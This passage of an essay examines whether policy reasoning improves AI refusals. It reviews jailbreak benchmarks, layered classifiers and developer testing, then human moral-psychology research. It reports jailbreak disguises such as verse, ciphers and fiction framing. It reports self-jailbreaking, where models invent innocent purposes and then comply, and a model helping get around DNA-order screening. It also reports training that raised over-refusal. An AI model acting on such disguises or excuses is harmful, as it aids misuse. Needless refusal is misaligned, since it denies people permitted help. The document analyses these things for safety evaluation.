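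The retrained model still made excuses. In about 37% of its safe answers, it supposed an innocent purpose in its chain of thought and refused anyway. Internally, it had become less compliant, so the extra training seems to have strengthened its resistance in general more than it improved its reasoning about who was asking. That kind of change can also raise over-refusal, as it did when Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1. The main safety results would not show this because they cover only harmful requests. Yong and Bach also did not test 50 direct refusals in place of the 50 reasoned ones, so the policy may have contributed little to the improvement.

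Better reasoning therefore does not guarantee better refusals. A safe chat model trained to reason about mathematics may stop refusing most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. This is a good reason to include safety in reasoning training, but it is weaker evidence that learning to reason caused the loss, since fine-tuning ordinary chat models on harmless data can also weaken their refusals. Training another copy of the model on the same 1,000 problems, with the solutions but no chains of thought, would show how much of the loss comes from learning to reason.

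Researchers also found in 2025 that long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken a model's internal refusal signal.

### How current models score

The companies behind the leading models do train them on safety, and their products resist attack far better than those nine models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that covers 56 models. It combines five tests, one of which checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The tests cover harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks and child abuse. They leave out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This avoids much of the disagreement over policy that complicated OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning.

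The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. A model that refuses everything can't get the top score, but the extra weight can make the index rank models differently than the harm gap does. For example, suppose refusals counted for 70% of a simple weighted average. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 0.90. One that refused 80% and answered 95% would score 0.85, even though its harm gap is larger (0.75 versus 0.69).

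Artificial Analysis pairs harmful and harmless requests by type of harm, not by disguise, so its index may miss the kind of failure Zhang and colleagues found with look-alike letters.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The rates are slightly higher for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, at 2.3% and 3.3%, and higher still for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 5.7% and 6.2%.

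Those rates are low for one attempt, but a patient attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 tries at 2.9%, or after 11 tries at 6.2%. Real attempts are not independent, because models refuse some requests much more reliably than others and attackers learn from their failures. In a public competition Gray Swan ran in the second half of November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

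The developers' own results are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card, or safety report, for two models the company added to ChatGPT in October. According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had. On prompts about serious biological and chemical threats, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 for safety, up from 0.954 for its predecessor, more than halving the shortfall from a perfect score. OpenAI also trained the models to use earlier messages to spot risks that a single message does not reveal. If this works, it should help them recognize harmful tasks that a user splits into innocent-looking parts within one conversation.

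Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version before its current model, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own app. This comparison is close to a test of written rules, since the model was the same with and without them. It doesn't show that reasoning about the rules caused the improvement, because a model can follow instructions without deliberating over them.

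The differences between companies can be much larger than those between one company's models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably on requests for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, so the estimated cost for each is $14,000 or more. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than $300 was enough. All four models can reason, so that ability evidently doesn't explain the difference.

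Open models tend to do worse. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly but with up to 99.4% under attack.

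### Several safeguards behind one score

These scores can't be credited to policy reasoning, because attackers of a commercial product also face defenses outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a combination of model alignment, safeguards that block requests or answers, and monitoring. Classifiers, like the guards described earlier, often do the blocking. Monitoring can lead a company to suspend an account, ending a series of attempts that might otherwise have succeeded.

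Suppose an attack has to get past a classifier and then past the model. Its chance of success is

P(success) = P(classifier misses it) × P(model complies | classifier misses it)

An attack success rate of 1% could mean that the classifier misses 2% of attacks and the model complies with half of those, or that the classifier misses half and the model complies with 2% of those. The model in the second case would be much better at refusing, but a test of the whole product would give both systems the same score.

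The classifier also makes improvements in the model hard to detect. If new training halved the first model's compliance, from 50% to 25%, the product's attack success rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%. A tester would need about 4,700 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level. About 55 attempts on each would be enough with the classifier switched off.

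SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) documents this problem in practice. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, tested the model under different safeguards. In one benchmark, an agent's task is to get around the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With all safeguards on, system-level blocks stopped every request. With the biological classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests.

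Testing the finished product, with its classifiers on, would have given a perfect score without showing how the model behaves on its own. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this benchmark without classifiers, so the new version was helping with requests that its predecessors refused. In some cases it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and went on helping. This lowers the immediate risk, but SecureBio notes that the help could still carry over to a harmful input. After hearing of the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests with classifiers off. The update is good for safety, but it is poor evidence of generalization because OpenAI knew about the failure when it made the change.

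The comparison between open and closed models has the same weakness. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, where the company's filters may block a request, and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker could do with each, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but the filters could account for part of any difference between the two groups. Artificial Analysis does distinguish refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface, and only the model's own refusals could be evidence of whether policy reasoning works.

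Some products pass flagged requests to a different model. When Claude Fable 5's filters flagged a question about cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators discovered these switches in the middle of their tests, recorded in a separate log and not in the response, and then had to separate the tasks Fable 5 had completed alone from those where Opus 4.8 had contributed. According to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no switch. That share could be far lower in a jailbreak test, which consists of the kind of requests that trigger a switch.

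Companies may also count an attack as a jailbreak only if it gets past the whole system. After a hacker published answers from Fable 5 on sensitive subjects, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the company's core safeguards. That standard is sensible for judging a product but less useful for testing whether the model refuses, since an answer the model should have declined may not count as a jailbreak.

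A low attack success rate against a known disguise may show only that the model has been trained to refuse it. Past-tense questions, verse and the common ciphers have been public for a year or more, and developers have every reason to train on them. OpenAI updated the safety data for GPT-6 Sol and Luna with lessons from real use, and it uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red in adversarial training against malicious instructions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops a model from learning the exact prompts, but a model trained on other harmful poems still has an advantage when a test item is a poem.

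### What a developer would have to publish

A developer could separate these effects much more easily than an outside researcher can. It should first publish the model's refusal rate with classifiers, fallback models and account monitoring switched off, alongside the rate for the finished product. SecureBio's assessment shows that OpenAI can already give a trusted tester versions without these safeguards.

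That would measure the model but not the effect of its reasoning. To measure that effect, the developer would have to train copies of one model on the same requests, with and without reasoning over a policy, as in the experiment proposed earlier for small open models. Training a full copy of a leading model is expensive, but the copies need to differ only in the final safety stages, and a company could start with one of its smaller models.

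The results would mean little without a record of which disguises were in the safety training. A list of families, such as verse, role-play and letter substitutions, would be enough to show which results concern familiar disguises, so the developer wouldn't need to release any prompts. Companies could fairly object that attackers would also learn from the list which families are missing. They could instead give it in confidence to an independent tester, who would test the model on a family that isn't on it and publish only the score.

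Even better, the developer could leave one family of jailbreaks out of the safety training on purpose. The resulting model would probably be easier to break with those jailbreaks, so the developer should run the test on a copy it never releases.

An average over all attacks would hide most of what such a test could reveal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) suggests that organisations publish attack success for each family of strategies with each model release. It also notes that several widely used benchmarks send only one message, and so understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Results by family would show, for example, whether policy reasoning helps with ciphers but not with false reasons, as the evidence on small models suggests it might. A company would also have to state the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the judge, and keep them the same for every copy.

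## Slow and intuitive moral judgement in people

OpenAI attributed jailbreaks partly to earlier models having to answer instantly. Letting a model reason first fits a common belief that people judge better when they stop to think than when they answer on impulse. Psychologists have tested this belief on moral questions for more than twenty years and found weaker support for it than most people would expect.

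### Two ways of reaching a judgement

Dual-process theories divide thinking into two kinds. Type 1 processes are quick, effortless and unconscious, like recognising a face. Type 2 processes are slow, conscious and effortful, like long division. The two can lead to different answers, and people who are rushed or distracted are more likely to give the Type 1 answer.

The psychologist Joshua Greene applied this idea to two puzzles from philosophy. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both choices trade one life for five, yet most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone to their death provokes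 a strong emotional reaction, which few people override, while the thought of hitting a switch does not. In this theory, intuition favours prohibitions on harming people, and deliberation favours weighing the consequences. Psychologists call the first kind of judgement deontological and the second utilitarian.

If Greene is right, deliberation could make a jailbreak more persuasive. A refusal resembles a prohibition on harming, and many persuasion attacks appeal to some greater good to justify an exception. A person who thought for longer would be more open to that argument. A model trained to reason over a policy has learned to deliberate differently, so the theory doesn't predict how it will behave. But the theory does mean that we can't assume more thought produces more refusals, even in people.

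### Brain scans and a stream of digits

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, ran two experiments with nine people each. Participants judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge, and others "impersonal", like the switch. The rest had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. In the second experiment, people also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction first. For the other dilemmas, approval and rejection times did not differ significantly.

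Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of the theory, that the scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer. The scans therefore don't show that one process produces approvals and another produces rejections. The timing result also failed on reanalysis. McGuire and colleagues found that it came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the harm. Without those, people were simply slower on personal dilemmas. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, accepted that the reanalysis had overturned the original interpretation, but argued that the theory did not depend on dividing dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones.

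An experiment that interferes with deliberation is a better test because it can show cause and effect. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008), Greene, Morelli and colleagues had 82 people read personal dilemmas on a screen. In one condition, digits scrolled past below the text and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This second task, called cognitive load, takes up attention needed for deliberation.

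The cognitive load slowed utilitarian judgements by about three quarters of a second and did not slow deontological ones. This fits the idea that approving of the harm takes more effort. But people approved just as often under load as without it, although the theory suggests they should have approved less often. For a comparison with AI models, how often people give each answer matters more than how long they take, because reasoning doesn't make a model safer if the model complies with harmful requests just as often without reasoning.

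### Larger samples

In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues repeated the test with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the larger of two experiments, half the participants had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. In the smaller one, some participants either watched a video while trying to ignore words on the screen or memorised seven-digit numbers, and the rest did an easier version of one of these tasks.

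The dilemmas included the switch, the footbridge, and a case in which a hospital watchman can redirect deadly fumes from three patients to one. The table shows the share of people who called the sacrifice morally right.

| Dilemma | Time pressure | Forced delay | Cognitive load | Easier task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
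| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| All dilemmas | 49% | 45% | 46% | 51% |

The two overall differences were in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. The clearest single effect was in the footbridge dilemma, where people in a hurry were more willing to push the stranger, the opposite of what Greene predicted.

The time limit may not have cleanly separated intuition from deliberation. The footbridge text is about 120 words long, which takes a typical reader half a minute, so some people may have run out of time to understand it. Guessing could explain the footbridge result, since approval would have risen from 15% to 25% if 29% of people had answered at random. But guessing would have moved the switch figure towards 50%, and it moved away from 50%. The researchers did check that time pressure makes people more intuitive, using a puzzle about drawing jellybeans from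 a bowl, but that check used a 7-second limit.

A fourth dilemma, about throwing an injured person off a sinking lifeboat, shows how much the facts of a case can affect people's judgements. In the first version of the load experiment, the person was going to die anyway, and about 70% of participants approved. When the researchers removed that detail for the second version, approval fell to about 20%. Different students took part in the two versions, but the gap is far larger than any effect of time or load in the study.

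*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies made participants hurried, distracted or tired, and others encouraged them to reflect. The average difference between groups was 0.06 standard deviations (*g* = 0.06), in the direction Greene predicts. If half of a hurried group approved of a sacrifice, an effect of this size would raise approval to about 53% in a group with time to think. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.12, so the average effect is unlikely to exceed about six percentage points.

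Even that small effect may be an artefact. Small studies with results against the theory seem to be missing from the journals, and one standard correction for this reduced the estimate to −0.02. Studies that combined several methods, such as instructions to think carefully plus a forced delay, should have influenced deliberation most, but their average effect was −0.09, slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

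Greene's theory loses a major part of its support even if, as a defender could argue, these methods don't reliably change how people think, because the experiments would then be uninformative. In studies that checked their method and found that it worked, the effect was 0.11, or only about five percentage points. It was statistically significant but not clearly larger than in the other studies.

Some dilemmas may need no deliberation. Trémolière and Bonnefon compared dilemmas in which one death would save five people with dilemmas in which it would save 500. Cognitive load made people less willing to trade one life for five but did not affect their willingness to trade one for 500. Perhaps anyone can see at once that 500 lives outweigh one, and thinking time matters only when the balance is less obvious. But Quinlan and Cohen describe other researchers who read the same results as suggesting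 that load increased approval in the 500-life case, because the number of lives made a difference only under load.

### Asking the same person twice

Most of these experiments compare one group with another, so they can't show what any individual would have said with more or less time. Bago and De Neys used a two-response method to get a quick and a slow answer from the same person in *The intuitive greater good* (2018). Participants read a moral dilemma and gave the first answer that came to mind, under a deadline and while holding a pattern of dots in memory. They then saw the dilemma again and answered with no memory task and as much time as they wanted.

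If utilitarian judgements come from deliberation correcting intuition, we would expect most people who ended up accepting the sacrifice to have rejected it at first. Quinlan and Cohen give approximate figures for three of the four possible patterns, and the fourth figure is the remainder.

| First answer | Considered answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the sacrifice | Accept | 74% |
| Reject it | Accept | 11% |
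| Reject it | Reject | 10% |
| Accept it | Reject | 5% |

People changed their answer about 16% of the time. Of those who accepted the sacrifice after deliberating, 87.5% had already accepted it in their first answer, so most utilitarian judgements did not require deliberation. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys calls the mistaken assumption that one type of answer comes only from deliberation "exclusivity". An earlier study, Białek and De Neys's *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), found evidence that even people who reject a sacrifice sense the case for it intuitively.

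The same figures are also consistent with some moral correction. About half of initial rejections turned into acceptances, whereas only about 6% of initial acceptances turned into rejections. Greene would expect this pattern if deliberation pushes people towards the greater good, but some first answers were probably slips that people later corrected. Suppose everyone had a settled view, 85% of those views favoured the sacrifice, and 13% of first answers were hasty mistakes. Then 11% of all answers would change from rejection to acceptance and 2% would change the other way, without anyone having reconsidered the morality of the case. That is close to the observed pattern, so we can't tell from this study whether people were correcting their moral judgements or just their slips.

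### How the method differs from cutting a model's reasoning short

The two-response method resembles that of Ri and colleagues, who cut reasoning models' chains of thought short or switched thinking off and compared the answers. The results look similar too, in that an early answer usually predicts the final one. People gave the same answer twice about 84% of the time, and switching thinking on or off left most of the models' majority outcomes unchanged.

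But putting a person under cognitive load differs from cutting a model's reasoning short. A person under load has less attention available and may not have taken in the whole dilemma. A model has no comparable second task, and cutting its reasoning doesn't change its capacity to process each token. If the cut comes after 20% of the chain of thought, the model still has the text it has already written, which may include a decoded request or a rule. A first answer with no chain of thought is the closer match, but that format may be unfamiliar to a model trained to reason before every answer, whereas everyone has practice at answering quickly.

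A model's second answer is also more independent of its first than a person's is. People remember what they said a minute ago and may stick to it to seem consistent, so the 84% could overstate how settled their views are. Researchers can collect a model's short and long answers in separate runs, so the model doesn't see one answer when it gives the other.

Researchers can also run a model several times from the same point. Eight answers show whether it would refuse 95% of the time or 55%, so they can separate slips from real changes. Bago and De Neys couldn't do this with people, because one quick answer doesn't show how easily the person could have answered differently.

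If the two answers agree, neither method proves that deliberation had no effect. Someone may reconsider a judgement thoroughly and reach the same conclusion, but might then be better able to resist a bad argument. To test this, an experimenter has to present them with one.

### Reasons that come after the judgement

Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) gives deliberation an even smaller role than Greene does. In Haidt's account, people normally reach a moral judgement by intuition and then reason to justify it, especially to others. This is moral rationalisation, and Haidt compares the person doing it to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth. He argues that people change their minds more often because someone else's words trigger a new intuition than because they thought the matter over alone.

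The best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, which Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described in a 2000 manuscript that never appeared in a journal. They told students stories about acts that most people find repugnant, written so that no one is harmed. In one, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and are glad they did it. Many students called this wrong and gave a reason, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded that reason, some students tried several others, admitted that they had none left, and still said the act was wrong.

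Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) gave a simpler explanation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. Many participants didn't believe the story's assurances that the siblings came to no harm. Their doubt gave them a reason to condemn the act, and an interviewer who insisted that no harm occurred was only telling them to ignore that reason. Others thought that breaking a moral norm was reason enough. Among people who accepted that the act was harmless, very few condemned it without being able to say why.

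This reply seriously weakens the original interviews as evidence that people judge without reasons. It doesn't rule out dumbfounding, which psychologists have since reproduced. How common it is depends on what they count as dumbfounding. Some people admit they have no reason, while others say something like "it's just wrong", which might mean that they couldn't find a reason or that they were stating a basic principle.

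The results of the larger experiments also fit Haidt's theory better than Greene's. Tinghög and colleagues note that if reasoning mostly justifies intuitions, hurried and unhurried people should give the same answers. On average, they nearly do. This support is weak, because the results would have been the same if hurrying people had failed to change how they think.

Refusals in AI models can be predicted from the first token of the reasoning, which fits Haidt's picture. Self-jailbreaking fits it less well than it seems to, because the excuse a model invents comes before the answer and makes compliance more likely. A pure rationalisation would not change the outcome. A chain of thought can therefore consist of poor excuses and still help cause the answer.

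### Strong and weak arguments

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether reflection can change a moral judgement as well as justify it. They gave people the story about incest between siblings, along with one of two arguments in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because of the risk of birth defects, which contraception removes. The weak one was that the act increased the amount of love in the world. Some participants judged the act immediately, and others had to wait two minutes first.

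People who answered immediately found the act about equally acceptable whichever argument they had read. Among those who answered after two minutes, people who had read the strong argument found the act more acceptable than people who had read the weak one. If people reasoned only to defend a fixed intuition, extra time should not have made the quality of an opposing argument matter more.

In another part of the study, people solved three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, either before or after judging dilemmas. Doing the puzzles first was supposed to make people more reflective, and those who did so gave more utilitarian answers. Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, organised repeats of 40 studies, including this one with 298 people and Greene's load experiment with 85. About 70% of the 40 replicated, but these two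 apparently did not replicate well. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, cite the project among the evidence that the effects of load and of reflective priming are hard to reproduce. The repeat of the puzzle study did not test the two arguments, so it isn't evidence for or against that more interesting result.

The design with two arguments would suit language models well. A tester could attach a sound justification to some requests and a spurious one to others, then vary how long the model reasons. If reasoning helps as Paxton and colleagues describe, the gap between the model's responses to good and bad justifications should widen as the model reasons for longer. Reasoning could help only where the flaw is visible in the text, so it would not help with a false reason worded exactly like a true one.

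Reflection might also make people more willing to excuse harm. Across many studies, people who do well on puzzles like these are more likely to accept a sacrifice in trolley dilemmas. Patil and colleagues (2021) linked accepting the sacrifice to reasoning in eight studies, although *Bright mind, moral mind?* found no relation to intelligence. Gouiran and Cova point out that most studies ask only whether the sacrifice is permissible. In earlier work by Royzman and colleagues, reflective people were more likely to call it permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), but no more likely to give the utilitarian answer that it is required.

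Gouiran and Cova then tested how people judged minor, uncomplicated wrongs. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people were more lenient, and this leniency helped explain their answers to the dilemmas. The studies compared different people, so they don't show that giving someone time makes them more lenient. They suggest that a habit of reflection can go with tolerance of rule-breaking, which a developer doesn't want in a model considering a harmful request.

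### Weighing harm and noticing it

Participants in trolley experiments are told who will die, how, and what the alternative is, so they don't have to decode a cipher or infer a hidden purpose. In terms of the five steps from request to answer, the dilemmas mostly test how people apply a rule once they have recognised the harm. They also have no agreed right answer, so a change of mind can't be scored as an improvement. Even if extra time to think had changed people's judgements greatly and reliably, these experiments couldn't show that deliberation helps anyone recognise a disguised harm.

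Moral dilemmas bear more directly on persuasion and role-play, where a model may recognise the harm and has to decide whether the stated benefit justifies an exception. In these dilemmas, what people think about seems to matter more than how long they think. People who refuse to push the stranger might be following a rule against killing, or they might be generally reluctant to act. Newer methods separate these explanations by varying whether a moral norm forbids or demands the action, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* asked people to consider the reasons for their choices. According to Kara-Yakoubian's report on the study, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025), this made their answers depend more on the norms but did not change how much they depended on consequences.

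That result is the opposite of what one would expect from Greene's theory, and it is more encouraging for policy reasoning. Someone who has to justify a choice may look for a rule that supports it, much as deliberative alignment trains a model to do. The result also resembles Le and colleagues' finding that a structured analysis helped AI judges spot attacks while extra free-form thinking did not.

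Experiments on punishment come closer to measuring discrimination, because they include both people who deserve punishment and people who don't. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or gain by cheating the other. They could then pay to punish their partner. Under time pressure, players who had cooperated punished cheats less often, while punishment of cooperative partners increased. Players also became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game.

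Hurried players' punishments depended less on what their partner had done, which is similar to a shrinking harm gap. The punishments didn't become uniformly harsher or softer. This result is some of the better evidence that time helps people treat different cases differently. However, the players already knew whether their partner had cheated, so the extra time helped them act on that knowledge.

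## How people apply rules and see through wording when they take time

In the experiments on dilemmas and punishment, participants knew who would suffer or who had cheated, but they had no written rule to apply. A model with a safety policy has a rule and must work out whether an unfamiliar request falls under it. Psychologists have studied similar tasks in people, such as applying a rule whose wording and aim conflict, or spotting a fraud that looks genuine.

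### No vehicles in the park

Since 1958, legal philosophers have argued about a sign that forbids vehicles in a park. H. L. A. Hart noted that it plainly bans cars but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working army truck that some townspeople want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck breaks the rule's text (the literal sense of its words) but not its purpose, which is presumably to keep visitors safe, because it endangers nobody. A galloping horse would endanger visitors without breaking the text.

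Judges face the same conflict, and two Irish courts with plenty of time to think resolved it differently. In 2019 the High Court denied citizenship to an Australian, Roderick Jones, because it read the law's requirement of a year of "continuous residence" as ruling out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal called that reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel.

Ordinary people also consider both a rule's text and its purpose. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), found that text influenced their verdicts more overall. Purpose had an influence when conditions encouraged spontaneous answers, but people followed the text more closely when conditions encouraged analysis.

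### Time pressure and the letter of the rule

Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, tested the effect of time on how 359 people applied eight everyday rules. In one, Mary bans shoes in her house to keep it clean. A guest in spotless new shoes would break the rule's text but not its purpose, while a guest in muddy socks would do the opposite.

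In half of the conditions, people had four seconds to say whether someone had violated the rule. In the other half, they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The table shows how often they found a violation.

| What the person broke | Under time pressure | After a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither text nor purpose | 7% | 6% |
| Purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Text only | 52% | 67% |
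| Both | 94% | 96% |

When a rule's text and purpose conflicted, delay moved verdicts towards the text by 15 to 17 percentage points. It made almost no difference when they agreed. The group sizes reported with these percentages add up to more people than the study recruited, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

The result replicated in a further experiment with 1,204 people and a four-point scale. People rated breaking a rule's text as a clearer violation than breaking its purpose. Averaged over the experiment's four versions, the difference was about 0.15 points under time pressure and about 0.57 points after a delay.

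Time may not be the only cause. People in the delayed groups also saw the story and the rule again and had to explain their answers in writing. In another of the experiments, people had no time limit but didn't have to wait or give reasons. For the five rules with an obvious purpose, they rated breaking the purpose as a clearer violation than breaking the wording, by about 2.8 to 2.6 on a four-point scale. Delayed participants in the replication tended to rate breaking the wording as the clearer violation of those rules. Rereading the rule and justifying an answer may therefore matter more than the extra time, which would make the experiment more relevant to models that recall a policy and write out their reasons.

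Deliberation could help a disguised request succeed by drawing attention to a policy's wording over its purpose. Suppose a policy forbids "instructions for damaging public property", and someone asks for a crime novel scene in which a character cuts down a stop sign, with every tool named. The request complies with the policy's wording but defeats its purpose. A careful reader might decide that a scene is not a set of instructions, while someone reacting quickly to the thought of a missing stop sign might not. Deliberation could also increase over-refusal, because people who took longer were more likely to condemn someone who had broken a rule's wording but not its purpose.

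We can work out a rough human version of the harm gap by treating a defeated purpose as the harm. Averaged over the cases in the table, people under time pressure found a violation 39 points more often when the rule's purpose was defeated than when it wasn't. After a delay, the difference was about 25 points. This narrowing is less certain than the shift towards the text, because in the study's main statistical test, delay strengthened the effect of the text but didn't reliably weaken the effect of the purpose.

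Quick judgements also depend on whether the rule-maker's aim is good. In the first of the experiments, 127 law students judged rules with good or evil purposes. Defeating a good purpose raised their ratings of violation by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, while defeating an evil one raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.35. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people consult their own moral sense of what happened. To do that, people need to know what happened, and the stories included this information explicitly, for example by mentioning the dirty carpets. A disguise that hides the bad outcome would remove much of the information a quick moral reaction depends on.

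A developer can reduce the conflict by stating a rule's purpose in its text. OpenAI's newer rule on crime does this by having the model consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model that read this rule closely would consider what the crime-novel scene would enable. Worked cases can serve a similar role if they include the reason for each decision.

### The same act in other words

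In *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021), 1,906 US residents judged the same actions more favourably when an agreeable term replaced a disagreeable one, such as "enhanced interrogation" for "torture". The researchers also compared working at a "slaughterhouse" with working at a "meat-processing plant", according to the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*. Participants considered both kinds of term largely truthful, and they rated people who used them as more trustworthy than liars.

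Walker and colleagues found that describing the action in more detail weakened the effect of euphemism but did not remove it. Part of the effect may therefore be a reasonable response to vagueness, since "enhanced interrogation" could cover milder treatment than "torture" does. The part that remains after the detail is added is harder to justify. This modestly supports having a model spell out in its reasoning what the user would receive. But the experimenters supplied the detail, whereas a model would have to infer it from a vague request and could get it wrong.

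Softer wording has similar effects on judgements of crime. Across experiments with 3,081 people, *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* found that euphemisms for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less serious and reduced people's desire to punish them. In *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, euphemisms made unethical business practices more acceptable, but they also made people judge ethical ones more favourably. Euphemisms may therefore make people more lenient in general without much changing how well they tell good conduct from bad.

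Translation isolates the effect of wording better, because it can keep all the information the same. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave people the footbridge dilemma in their native language or in one they had learned later. In the first experiment, with 317 people, 20% said they would push the man in their native language and 33% in the foreign one. In the second, with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%. Language had no such effect in the switch dilemma, where 81% said they would divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

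Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the effect. Guessing could have raised the footbridge figure from 18% to 44% only if about four fifths of the foreign-language group had answered at random, which would also have lowered the switch figure from 81% to about 56%. Culture doesn't explain the effect either, since both Spanish speakers using English and English speakers using Spanish were more willing to push the man. However, whole classes answered in the same language in the second experiment, so differences between classes could have affected the result.

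Later work has found a smaller foreign language effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, and there was no reliable effect for impersonal ones. An effect of 0.32 would raise the share willing to push from 18% to about 28%, well short of the 44% found earlier. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes another meta-analysis that also found an effect only for personal dilemmas, and the effect was very small.

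Reviewers disagree about whether fluency matters. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that more proficient speakers were less likely to make the utilitarian choice, which would bring them closer to native speakers. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found no effect of proficiency, but found that the similarity between the two languages mattered.

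Costa and colleagues think a foreign language provokes less emotion, which leaves people freer to weigh harms and benefits. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*. They found weaker emotions in both the footbridge and switch dilemmas, but judgements changed only in the footbridge dilemma, and the weaker emotions did not account for that change. In other scenarios, language affected judgements when the action broke a social or moral norm, so Geipel and colleagues propose that people have less access to norms in a foreign language.

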